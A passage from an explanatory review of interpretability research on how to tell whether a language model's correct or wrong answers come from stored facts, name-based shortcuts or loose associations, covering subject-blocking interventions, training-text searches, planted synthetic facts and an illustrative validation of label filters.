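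The researchers conclude that tracing and editing measure different things. Causal tracing shows which states carry information about the answer while the model processes a query. Editing shows where a change to the weights can alter the answer, but an edit in one layer may override information that the model adds in several others. A successful edit, whether in the middle MLP layers or elsewhere, therefore does not show whether the model stores a fact at PrISM's peak.

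The 652 facts were those that GPT-J completed correctly, so they may include shortcuts and guesses. Separating the kinds of answer might still not make the tracing and editing results agree more, because ROME writes a new association into the model and could do so equally well for a person whose country the model had only guessed.

### Newer models

The evidence for separate patterns comes from three models: GPT-2 XL (2019) and two versions of Llama 2 (2023). No one appears to have published a replication of the PrISM experiments on a newer model.

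Results will probably differ in other models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* found that attention in early layers contributes to factual recall in both DeepSeek and Qwen-based models, and that in the Qwen-based ones it contributes more than the MLP layers at the last subject token. Tracing only the MLP layers in such a model might therefore show no clear peak for exact fact recall, even if every label were correct. A replication should trace attention as well. This would also show whether early attention contributes only when the model recalls a fact or whenever it processes a name.

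## Labelling answers by their dependence on the subject

PrISM's labels do not measure what a model used to reach an answer. A researcher with access to the model's internal states can test this by blocking information about the subject from reaching the answer and seeing what changes. If the output barely changes, the answer depended little on the subject.

Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort answers this way in *Large Language Models Do NOT Really Know What They Don't Know*. Many methods for detecting hallucinations (false statements by a model) rely on the assumption that a model's internal states differ when its answer is false. The researchers suspected that the states differ for only some false answers.

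### Blocking the subject and measuring the change

They labelled the answers in four steps.

1. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, covering father, mother, spouse and date of birth, and used one template for each relation, such as "The name of the father of [X] is". They left out relations like citizenship because a model can often guess the answer from the name.
2. They ran Meta's LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on every query. A program extracted the answer and compared it with the recorded object, and another language model judged the cases that did not match.
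3. They ran each query again with attention to the subject's tokens blocked, and measured how far the output probabilities had moved.
4. They averaged this change over all correct answers and used the average as a threshold. A wrong answer above it counts as dependent on the subject.

The measure in the third step is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares two sets of probabilities, $P$ and $Q$, with their average $M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$:

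$$\text{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}$$

With logarithms to base 2, it is 0 when the two sets are identical and 1 when they have no possible answer in common.

Suppose a model can give only two answers when asked where Barack Obama was born. It gives "Honolulu" a probability of 0.9 and "Chicago" 0.1. When it can't read the name, it gives each answer 0.5. The average probabilities are 0.7 for "Honolulu" and 0.3 for "Chicago". The first sum is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.3) = 0.168, and the second is 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.7) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.3) = 0.126. The divergence is the average of the two sums, 0.147. If the model had first given "Honolulu" 0.6 instead of 0.9, the divergence would be only 0.007.

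Unlike the total effect in causal tracing, this measure covers the whole output and ignores the direction of the change. It would also be 0.147 if blocking the name raised the probability of "Honolulu" from 0.5 to 0.9. In GPT-2 XL, blocking the subject raises the probability of answers that the wording suggests, so the divergence can be high even when the subject makes the answer less likely. Researchers labelling individual answers should also record whether the answer's probability fell.

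### Three classes of answer

Cheang and colleagues explain their classes with the query "Barack Obama was born in the city of". "Honolulu" is correct. "Chicago" is wrong, but the training text often mentions Obama with Chicago, so the model may have produced it because of his name. "Tokyo" is wrong and has no particular connection with him. The query is only an illustration, since the dataset contains no birthplaces.

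| Class | Example | Change when the subject is blocked | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual association | Honolulu | Not used for the label | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated hallucination | Chicago | Above the threshold | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated hallucination | Tokyo | Below the threshold | 7,381 | 7,655 |

About 16% of LLaMA's wrong answers are therefore labelled associated. A wrong answer gets this label only if it depends on the subject more than the average correct answer does, so the unassociated class probably includes many errors that depend on the subject to some extent.

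Using one threshold for all four relations may also distort the counts. The first word of a birth date has few plausible values, while a father's name could begin with any of hundreds of tokens, so the typical divergence may differ between these relations. Setting a separate threshold for each relation would avoid this.

### False answers that resemble correct ones

Inside LLaMA, associated errors look much like correct answers. The average size of the subject's states is almost the same for both (a ratio of about 0.99), but it is smaller for unassociated errors from the first layer on (about 0.96 of the size for correct answers). Attention carries as much from the subject to the final position for associated errors as for correct answers, and much less for unassociated errors.

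In early layers, the states at the final position are similar across queries, with a cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of about 0.9. By layer 25, the similarity has dropped to about 0.2 among correct answers and among associated errors, as information about each subject arrives. Among unassociated errors, it is still about 0.5.

The researchers then tested five signals that others had proposed for detecting hallucinations. They report the AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance. These are the results for LLaMA:

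| Signal | Correct answers against associated errors | Correct answers against unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| State at the last subject token | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention from the final position to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| State at the final position | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Page views of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Probability and page views do not separate associated errors from correct answers at all. A test set that selects recalled facts by confidence and popularity can therefore include answers that come from a loose association. The state at the final position separates them somewhat better than chance, so the evidence does not support the claim that internal states contain no sign of whether an answer is true. The version published in July 2026, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, has a more careful subtitle, in which internal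 states "mainly" reflect recall.

Training a model to refuse produced a similar contrast. After LLaMA was trained to decline 1,000 queries with unassociated errors and to keep answering 1,000 others correctly, it refused 82% of new queries with unassociated errors. It refused queries with associated errors about as often (28%) as those it had answered correctly (29.5%). When trained on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new queries of that kind.

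### Associated errors and popular subjects

Among the least-viewed subjects, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors and 1% were associated errors, which leaves about 5% correct. Among the most-viewed subjects, associated errors rose to 14%. Cheang and colleagues say this contradicts earlier work linking popularity to hallucination, but although associated errors become more common as popularity rises, errors as a whole still become rarer.

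PrISM's page-view requirement for exact fact recall therefore removes many guesses, but it keeps the subjects for whom a model has learned the most associations. If loose associations produce more wrong answers about popular people, they may well produce more correct answers about them too.

Other recent results suggest that popularity alone is not the cause. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) examined wrong answers on PopQA that stay the same across repeated runs and are hard to detect. The subject's popularity predicted which errors were of this kind with an AUROC of 0.41, slightly worse than chance. The paper follows answers through the steps of a denoising process, so its result may differ from LLaMA's because of the type of model. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026), models choosing between two scientists made fewer errors when the wrong one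 was more famous. Both studies measured fame, whereas the Chicago example depends on a connection between two particular names.

### Correct answers in a single class

The study splits wrong answers by their dependence on the subject but keeps all correct answers together, on the assumption that they inherently depend on it. However, the threshold for the split is the average divergence of the correct answers, so some of them must fall below it unless all have the same divergence. If the values are spread evenly around the average, about half of LLaMA's 3,506 correct answers fall below it and would have been labelled unassociated had they been wrong.

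Applying the same rule to both kinds of answer gives four groups:

| | Large change when the subject is blocked | Small change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | A recalled fact, a loose association or a clue in the name | A likely answer for almost anyone, a lucky guess or a fact with a weak effect |
| Wrong | Associated error | Unassociated error |

The assumption is more reasonable for these relations than for most of those in PrISM. "The name of the mother of" suggests no particular answer, so a model will rarely be right without using the subject. But the subject's name can still be a clue. One of the paper's example queries asks for the father of Joe Biden. His father was also called Joseph Biden, so a model could get this right by repeating the son's name. Blocking the subject would remove that clue, and the model would no longer answer correctly.

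Loose associations are harder to exclude. A model may name a man as an actress's spouse only because the two often appear together in its training text. Blocking her name has the same effect whether he is her husband or her co-star, but the answer counts as a factual association in the first case and an associated hallucination in the second.

The similarity between associated errors and correct answers therefore has two possible explanations. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the model goes through the same recall process whether the stored association is true or false. Alternatively, many of the correct answers may be loose associations that happen to be right. A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by asking about a different relation for the same subject. If the model also names the man when asked for the actress's father, it has probably not stored the fact that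 he is her husband.

### Labels from the mechanism under study

A label based on an intervention is a problem when researchers use it to study the mechanism that the intervention disturbs. Cheang and colleagues defined unassociated errors as those that change little when the model cannot attend to the subject, then reported that attention carries little from the subject in these errors. The definition makes that finding almost inevitable. It also partly determines the detectors' results, since a detector that responds to dependence on the subject will do well on errors selected for low dependence and badly on those selected for high dependence.

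The researchers reply that other interventions agree with the labels. Replacing the subject's MLP outputs with corrupted ones also changes the output a lot for correct answers and associated errors, and less for unassociated errors. Replacing states at the final position gives the same pattern. This shows that the labels do not depend on one technical detail of blocking attention. But information about the subject can reach the final position only through attention. If blocking that route barely changes the output, corrupting the information that passes through it should barely change the output either, so the agreement supports the labels less than agreement from an unrelated test would.

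The size of the subject's states is better evidence. The model computes these states before the rest of the query, so what the final position reads from them cannot affect them. Page views are even more independent, because they come from outside the model. Both measures differ between the two classes of error, so the labels reflect something besides the intervention, possibly just how familiar the subject is. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026), a study of a Polish language model, reports that recognition of a person or thing comes long before reliable recall of facts about it.

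The circularity affects some conclusions more than others. If a researcher selected correct answers that depend strongly on the subject and ran causal tracing on them, a large total effect would be expected. But the selection does not determine where in the network the effect is largest, or whether MLP layers or attention contribute more, so a peak in the middle MLP layers would still be a finding.

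### Which word drives the answer

*When the Wrong Key Wins* (Tong, Bai and colleagues, 2026) intervenes on single words and phrases instead of blocking the whole subject as one unit. In one example, the model has to choose between Eric Clapton and Rod Stewart. The correct answer is the musician associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the All-Stars, which rules out Clapton. The model chooses Clapton anyway, possibly because it connects him more strongly with the record label.

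To measure the influence of a keyword $k$ in a prompt $x$, they compare the two candidates' scores with and without it:

$$m(x) = \ell(y_w \mid x) - \ell(y_r \mid x), \qquad u_k = m(x) - m(x \setminus k)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token of the wrong answer $y_w$ or the right answer $y_r$. To remove a keyword, the researchers replace its input vectors with the average vector of the vocabulary, so every other word stays in place. A positive $u_k$ means the keyword favours the wrong answer.

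They applied this to ScientistQA, Hu and colleagues' set of questions about pairs of scientists. They used Llama-3.1-8B and only questions for which separate tests indicated that the model had the relevant facts. The size of a keyword's average effect was 0.453 in 454 wrong answers and 0.500 in 612 correct ones, while phrases of the same length that named no attribute had almost no effect. Strong dependence on a keyword is therefore just as common when the model is right. Wrong and correct answers differ in how the keywords combine, with two strong keywords favouring opposite answers in 19.3% of pairs for wrong answers and 13.7% for correct ones.

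In 91 wrong answers with such a conflict, the researchers removed one keyword at a time and sampled ten new answers.

| Keyword removed | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| The one favouring the wrong answer | 52.4% |
| The one favouring the right answer | 15.4% |
| Both | 25.9% |

Removing a random phrase instead of the misleading keyword left the figure at 38.0%, so the gain did not come merely from disturbing the prompt. Identifying the misleading keyword requires the correct answer, which a test set already includes.

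For cases without a known answer, Tong and colleagues trained a detector on what happens when the most influential phrase is removed. A model that was wrong often switches to the right answer, while one that was right tends to become undecided. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.910 on the questions whose facts the model had, and 0.794 on the full set. Of the detector's 127 inputs, 80 come from hidden states, so these figures do not measure the effect of removing words alone.

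A further experiment supports the idea that such preferences come from frequency in training. The researchers trained three small models on sentences about invented people and varied how often each person appeared with an institution. The more unequal the exposure, the more a mention of the institution favoured the person who had appeared with it more often. The effect was about ten times as large in Ministral as in Llama.

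The same approach could help label correct answers that depend on a name. For "Thomas Ong is a citizen of", a researcher could remove "Thomas" and "Ong" separately. If "Singapore" remains just as probable without "Thomas", the surname is probably enough to produce it. If the probability drops sharply, the answer depends on the full name, as it would if the model were recalling a fact about one person. Like the name filter, this test works best for common surnames.

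### When to label by intervention

Intervention is better than PrISM's prompt filter for testing whether the wording produced a particular answer. The filter treats all Canadians alike, whereas blocking the subject tests each answer separately and can keep an example about a Canadian whose name raises the probability of "Canada" well above what the wording alone produces. Intervention also works for models like Qwen3, where page views are a poor guide, as long as the researcher can run the model and change its internal states.

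Labelling answers by their dependence on the subject cannot replace the name filter or a count of training passages, since recalled facts, loose associations and guesses from names all depend on the subject. Those external labels are also better for a study of attention or causal tracing, because they do not fix in advance how much the subject matters. For such a study, a researcher can select the queries with filters and passage counts, then report the results with and without the answers that barely change when the subject is blocked.

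## Checking labels against known causes

Filters like PrISM's can wrongly flag an answer that the model recalled or pass one that came from a shortcut. To measure how often each error happens, researchers need answers whose real cause is known. They can use invented subjects to find shortcuts that the filters miss, but not to measure how often the filters discard recalled facts.

A researcher can get test cases by searching the training text to rule out one explanation of an answer, or by training a model on text that creates the cause.

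### Ruling out a shortcut by search

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can combine two stored facts without writing out the step between them. In one example, the model must complete a sentence with the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. It could answer "United States" by recalling that she was born in 1984 and that the United States hosted the Games that year, or because its training text often mentions her with that country.

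The researchers built SOCRATES, a set of 7,232 two-step queries, to exclude the second explanation. They started with about 100,000 queries based on Wikidata and searched six public corpora containing about 4.8 billion different documents. They dropped a query if any document contained both its first subject and its final answer, under any of the names Wikidata lists for them. About 32,000 queries passed, and they then reduced the size of the largest group, in which the intermediate step is a year.

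This method needs two-step questions, because the two facts behind such a question can come from different documents. A text that states a single fact has to mention both its subject and its object, so with one-step questions the same search would remove every fact the model could have learned directly.

The researchers also excluded queries that a model could answer by other routes.

| Other route to the answer | What the researchers excluded |
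|---|---|
| The subject's name suggests the step in between | Universities and people whose country GPT-3.5 Turbo or Claude 3 Haiku could guess from the name. The University of Washington is out, but Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel, stays in |
| Another fact about the subject has the same answer | For example, events held in the person's own country of birth, which rules out the Johansson query itself |
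| The wording suggests the answer | Queries that the model still answers correctly when "the person" replaces the name, or when the whole phrase about the person is missing |
| The model does not answer directly | Answers that list several candidates or state the step in between first |

Yang and colleagues then measured how often a model answers the two-step query correctly when it knows both single facts. GPT-4o answered 7.6% of queries correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 8.4%. The two models scored 84.5% and 82.6% when the intermediate answer was a country, but only 5.7% and 6.7% when it was a year. The overall scores are close to the year scores because years account for 6,975 of the 7,232 queries.

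The average score across models was about three times as high on a comparison set with almost the same mix of relations but none of these exclusions. Shortcuts are a likely reason, but the comparison removed all the exclusions at once, so it cannot show how much the co-occurrence search contributed. The search also tends to remove famous subjects, because they appear alongside more things, and models may be better at combining facts about famous people.

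The choice of the second fact affects how many queries remain. The researchers checked an older set of two-step questions about celebrities against one corpus and found the subject and answer together for 7,415 of 8,693 questions. They appeared together for all 468 questions about the capital of a celebrity's country, but for only 96 of the 468 that asked for the country's name in Urdu.

### Two names that never meet in training

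For most models, the six corpora are only a substitute for the real training text, so Yang and colleagues also searched for the remaining pairs on the web using Google. When they removed every pair that Google found together, scores on country queries fell by only a relative 3% on average across the five models that still had at least 30 cases.

For OLMo 7B, they could search the training text and follow the model through 557 saved versions. They found 110 cases in which the subject and the answer never appeared in the same training sequence, OLMo learned both single facts at some point, and it never seemed to be guessing. OLMo gave the correct two-step answer at some point in 13 of these cases, and in 12 of them it did so only after learning both single facts.

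We would expect this order if OLMo combined the facts, but two-step questions are harder and would probably come later anyway. A single correct answer in any of the 557 versions also counted as a success. The stronger evidence is that OLMo had no passage from which to learn a direct link between the two names.

Even in the complete training text, a string search can miss such a link because it doesn't match pronouns or descriptions like "the actress". The entity matching in *LMEnt* would catch some of these. A search for full names also misses a shortcut based on other people with the same surname, so the separate name check is necessary.

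The results for countries also make a zero count less reliable as evidence of a shortcut. Suppose a model's training text never mentions the invented poet Ebba Tornell together with Sweden, but says that she was born in Malmö. The model could combine this with the fact that Malmö is in Sweden and answer correctly, without guessing or relying on her name as a clue. A researcher who wants examples of known shortcuts should therefore also search for the subject together with towns in the country.

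### Text that states a fact and text that implies it

Training on invented facts gives more control. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 countries with their capitals and gave each capital an animal it is famous for. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and famous for its lion. They then trained existing models on one of two kinds of text.

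The first kind of text states each fact in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The second kind implies the fact. One passage gives four cities a colour each, with green for Copperton, and ends by saying that the capital of Andoria is green. Other passages are multiple-choice questions whose answer is only a letter. These passages weaken the co-occurrence of Andoria and Copperton, because within each one Andoria appears with the wrong cities as often as with the right one. They don't remove it, because the wrong cities change at random between passages, so Copperton is still the city that appears most often with Andoria overall.

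The researchers used two ratios to test what the models had learned about a subject $h$, relation $r$ and object $t$:

$$\text{comparison} = \frac{P(t \mid r, h)}{P(t' \mid r, h)} \qquad\qquad \text{negation} = \frac{P(t \mid r, h)}{P(t \mid \neg r, h)}$$

Here $t'$ is another object of the same type, and $\neg r$ is the relation with "not" added. Models trained on stated facts had a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio close to 1. They gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after the same sentence without "not". Both ratios were high for models trained on implied facts.

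The next table shows how well LLaMA 3 8B could use the facts.

| Task | Trained on stated facts | Trained on implied facts |
|---|---|---|
| Simple question | 100% | 100% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Question in reverse, from capital to country | 52.5% | 97.5% |
| Comparing the animals of two cities | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Two steps, from country to animal | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The multiple-choice row means little if the training text included the multiple-choice passages, as noted in the paper's appendix. This is less of a problem for the other rows, and a test on real facts recently added to Wikipedia gave a smaller difference in the same direction. LLaMA 3 8B answered 27.4% of multi-step questions correctly before training, 61.3% after training on stated facts and 74.6% after training on implied ones.

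To find where the model had stored the new information, Zhang and colleagues reset the weights to their original values layer by layer. After training on stated facts, accuracy on simple questions depended mainly on the middle layers, while accuracy on the harder tasks depended on the lowest third. After training on implied facts, the lowest third mattered for both. When they reset the upper two thirds and trained on the stated facts again, accuracy on two-step questions rose from 38.8% to 51.2%.

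The first row of the table is the most worrying for someone building a test set, because simple questions cannot distinguish the two kinds of training. PrISM's rewordings would probably not help much, since the stated facts already came in ten wordings. The layer results also raise doubts about causal tracing. If ordinary training works the same way, a peak in the middle layers could reflect a word association instead of a usable fact. But resetting weights and restoring states are different interventions, so the layers they identify may not correspond.

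### Planting a surname rule

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* instead plants a shortcut in the training data, where a person's surname can predict an attribute. The researchers invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, including birth city, university and employer. They matched every surname to a value for an attribute. A person with that surname received the matching value with probability $\rho$ and a random one otherwise. The researchers then trained models similar to GPT-2 on 50 texts about each of 10,000 of these people.

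To test methods for detecting invented answers, the researchers took 2,000 people from the training text and changed their middle names to create people who weren't in it. They then asked the model where each person in both groups was born. A good detector should separate the two groups, even though they share first names and surnames. The researchers tried several measures of the model's uncertainty, a score based on attention and a classifier trained on internal states. Some worked well when surnames carried no information ($\rho = 0$), but they did much worse when $\rho$ reached 0.9. The same happened when the researchers continued training SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

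Training the models to output "I don't know" did not solve the problem. As $\rho$ rose, models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people.

The paper explains the failure with a simplified mathematical model. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, and in one region 99% of the labels are +1, so the average label there is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. The researchers prove that, under certain conditions, a predictor that fits every training example and still generalises well will give values close to 0.98 for new examples in this region. A threshold on confidence therefore cannot separate new examples from memorised ones.

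This design produces known shortcuts, but a correct answer about a trained person isn't always a known case of recall. If 90% of the people called Volkov were born in Moscow, a model can answer "Moscow" for another Volkov whether or not it has stored that person's birthplace. Only people whose birthplace differs from the one their surname suggests can provide clear cases of recall, and at $\rho = 0.9$ they make up at most a tenth of the set. A researcher should therefore give the people with trained facts surnames that don't predict birthplace.

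The researchers also tested existing models, including GPT-5, on real questions. The models were more confident when the names in the question and in their answer appeared together in more Wikipedia articles. For instance, when asked which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020, a model answered the Association for Computing Machinery. The correct answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Articles that mention "computer scientist" overlap about eight times as much with articles on the Association as with articles on the Academy. This fits the shortcut explanation, but nobody planted the link, so the cause of the answer remains an inference.

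### A baseline for knowing nothing about anyone

A planted fact is a useful test case only if the model has learned it as a fact about the person it describes. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic biographies. In one of two checks that the models had learned facts this way, they divided the sentence templates differently for each person and tested the model only on wordings it had not seen for that person, so correct answers could not come from memorised sentences.

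Second, they calculated how well a model could do if it knew how common each answer was but nothing about individuals. Its average loss, a measure of how improbable it finds the correct answers, would equal the entropy of the answers:

$$H = -\sum_v p(v) \ln p(v)$$

With 100 equally common birthplaces, this baseline is $\ln 100 = 4.61$. If people's names are unrelated to their birthplaces, a model with a lower loss must have stored information about individual people.

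A planted surname rule breaks that condition, and the baseline has to change with it. Suppose the rule has a strength of 0.9. The birthplace that a surname suggests then has a probability of 0.901, and each of the other 99 has a probability of 0.001. The entropy given the surname is

$$-0.901 \ln 0.901 - 99 \times 0.001 \ln 0.001 = 0.78$$

A model that had learned only the rule would reach a loss of 0.78. It would seem to know a great deal about individuals if that loss were compared with 4.61.

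Zucchet and colleagues found that their models learned in three phases. The models quickly learned how common each answer was, then stayed at that baseline for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people, and finally learned facts about individuals. A version saved during the middle phase would make a good control for a test set. It has learned the general statistics but almost nothing about individuals, so if the test set labels any of its answers as exact fact recall, those labels are wrong.

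In the last phase, the models also began to give confident wrong answers about people absent from the training text, though with less confidence than for people in it. High confidence about an unknown person can therefore arise without a planted shortcut, and a researcher who attributes every such answer to the surname rule will overcount its use.

### Facts that models recall but cannot use

Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on biomedical and academic facts. Before training, the models could recall at most about 6% of these facts. Two of the facts were that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug Mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The two-step question combining them was which drug targets the proteins expressed in embryos.

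After training, the models recalled 97% to nearly 100% of the single facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the two-step questions correctly. The true gap may be smaller, because many proteins are expressed in embryos and only the drug from the training pair counts as correct.

Dai and colleagues then copied the model's own state at the subject from one layer into another while it processed the two-step question. This adds no outside information. Copying between the best layers multiplied accuracy by 2.2 to 6.2. For a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on the biomedical questions rose from 7.8% to 44.0%. Copying a state from an unrelated fact raised it to only 15.0%. Copying worked best from early and late layers into middle ones. The researchers conclude that training had stored the facts where the model could recall them directly but the layers that combine facts could not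 use them. Choosing the best layers requires knowing the correct answer, so 44.0% is an upper limit on what copying the state can achieve.

This offers another explanation for Zhang and colleagues' results. Their models may have stored the stated facts properly but failed to use them, rather than learning only which words occur together. In SOCRATES, GPT-4o rarely combined two facts through a year even when it knew both, yet it answered 92.8% of the queries in the whole set when it could write out the steps. Failure on a two-step question is therefore weak evidence that a model has not stored an individual fact.

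### A worked validation

None of these studies tested PrISM's filters, but their methods can be combined to do so. The following design and all its numbers are illustrative.

A researcher invents 1,000 people. The training text states the country of the first 500 in many wordings, and their surnames don't predict it. The other 500 are not in the training text, but it includes their surnames in texts about several thousand other people, whose country always follows from their surname. The researcher records the country suggested by the surname as the correct answer for these 500, so the surname rule gives correct answers, as shortcuts do in a known subset.

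Before applying the filters, the researcher checks that the planting worked. A second copy of the model, trained without the 500 facts, should fail on the first group. In the second group, changing a person's surname to one linked with another country should change the answer. The researcher excludes answers that fail these checks because their cause is uncertain.

The researcher then keeps the correct answers that meet PrISM's confidence standard and runs the filters on them. The researcher doesn't use page views, because invented people have none.

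| | People with trained facts | People with only a surname cue |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 500 | 500 |
| Correct and confident | 450 | 400 |
| Flagged by a filter | 63 | 320 |
| Not flagged | 387 | 80 |
| Mislabelled | 63 of 450 (14%), as shortcuts | 80 of 400 (20%), as recall |

The filters label 387 + 80 = 467 answers as recall, and 80 of these, or 17%, are wrong. This last figure applies only to the mix of answers in the test. If $s$ is the share of shortcuts among a model's confident correct answers, $m$ the share of shortcuts that the filters miss and $f$ the share of recalled facts that they flag, the share of wrong labels in the recall set is

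$$\frac{s\,m}{s\,m + (1-s)(1-f)}$$

With $m = 0.20$ and $f = 0.14$, about 5% of the recall set is mislabeled if shortcuts make up a fifth of the answers, and about 48% if they make up four fifths. The same filters can therefore produce a much less accurate set for one relation than for another.

The miss rate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the 400 answers are independent. But if they involve only 50 surnames, the filter will tend to catch or miss everyone with the same surname together, and the margin could be closer to 11 points. Adding more surnames is better than adding more people with each surname. A researcher who adjusts the filters to reduce these errors should measure the final rates on surnames not used in the adjustment.

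The same people could test other labels, such as those based on blocking attention to the subject.

### From planted facts to ordinary ones

Error rates measured this way may not apply to facts that a model learned in ordinary training. Dai and colleagues found that short, intensive training on new facts can store them where the rest of the model makes little use of them. Such training can also make the model less accurate on facts it learned earlier. When Zucchet and colleagues trained their models on new people, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the models had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in texts about the original people helped accuracy recover but did not prevent the initial drop. A researcher who plants facts in an existing model should therefore test the model on older facts before and after the training.

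Training a model from scratch avoids this problem, but usually means using a small model and artificial text. The default model in the biography experiments had 44 million parameters, not counting those for its vocabulary, and every sentence gave the person's name and the kind of attribute before the answer. Planted cues are also simpler than real ones. A real surname like Lee points to several countries, and a filter that finds a clear invented rule may miss such a partial cue. Its miss rate on real cues would then be higher than the 20% in the example.

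Searching real training text avoids these differences, but it is possible only for models whose developers publish that text, such as OLMo and Pythia. Even for these models, a search can rule out a direct association but can't prove how the model reached its answer.

The two approaches can check each other on an open model. A researcher could plant 1,000 people in OLMo and search its original training text for real people whose country it names correctly. Some would have names that don't suggest their country but many passages that state it. Others would have names that suggest their country but no passage linking them to it or its towns. If the filters make errors at similar rates on the planted and the real people, those rates are a reasonable estimate for similar models with closed training data. If the rates differ, the rates for real people are the better guide, even though the causes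 of the model's correct answers about them are less certain.
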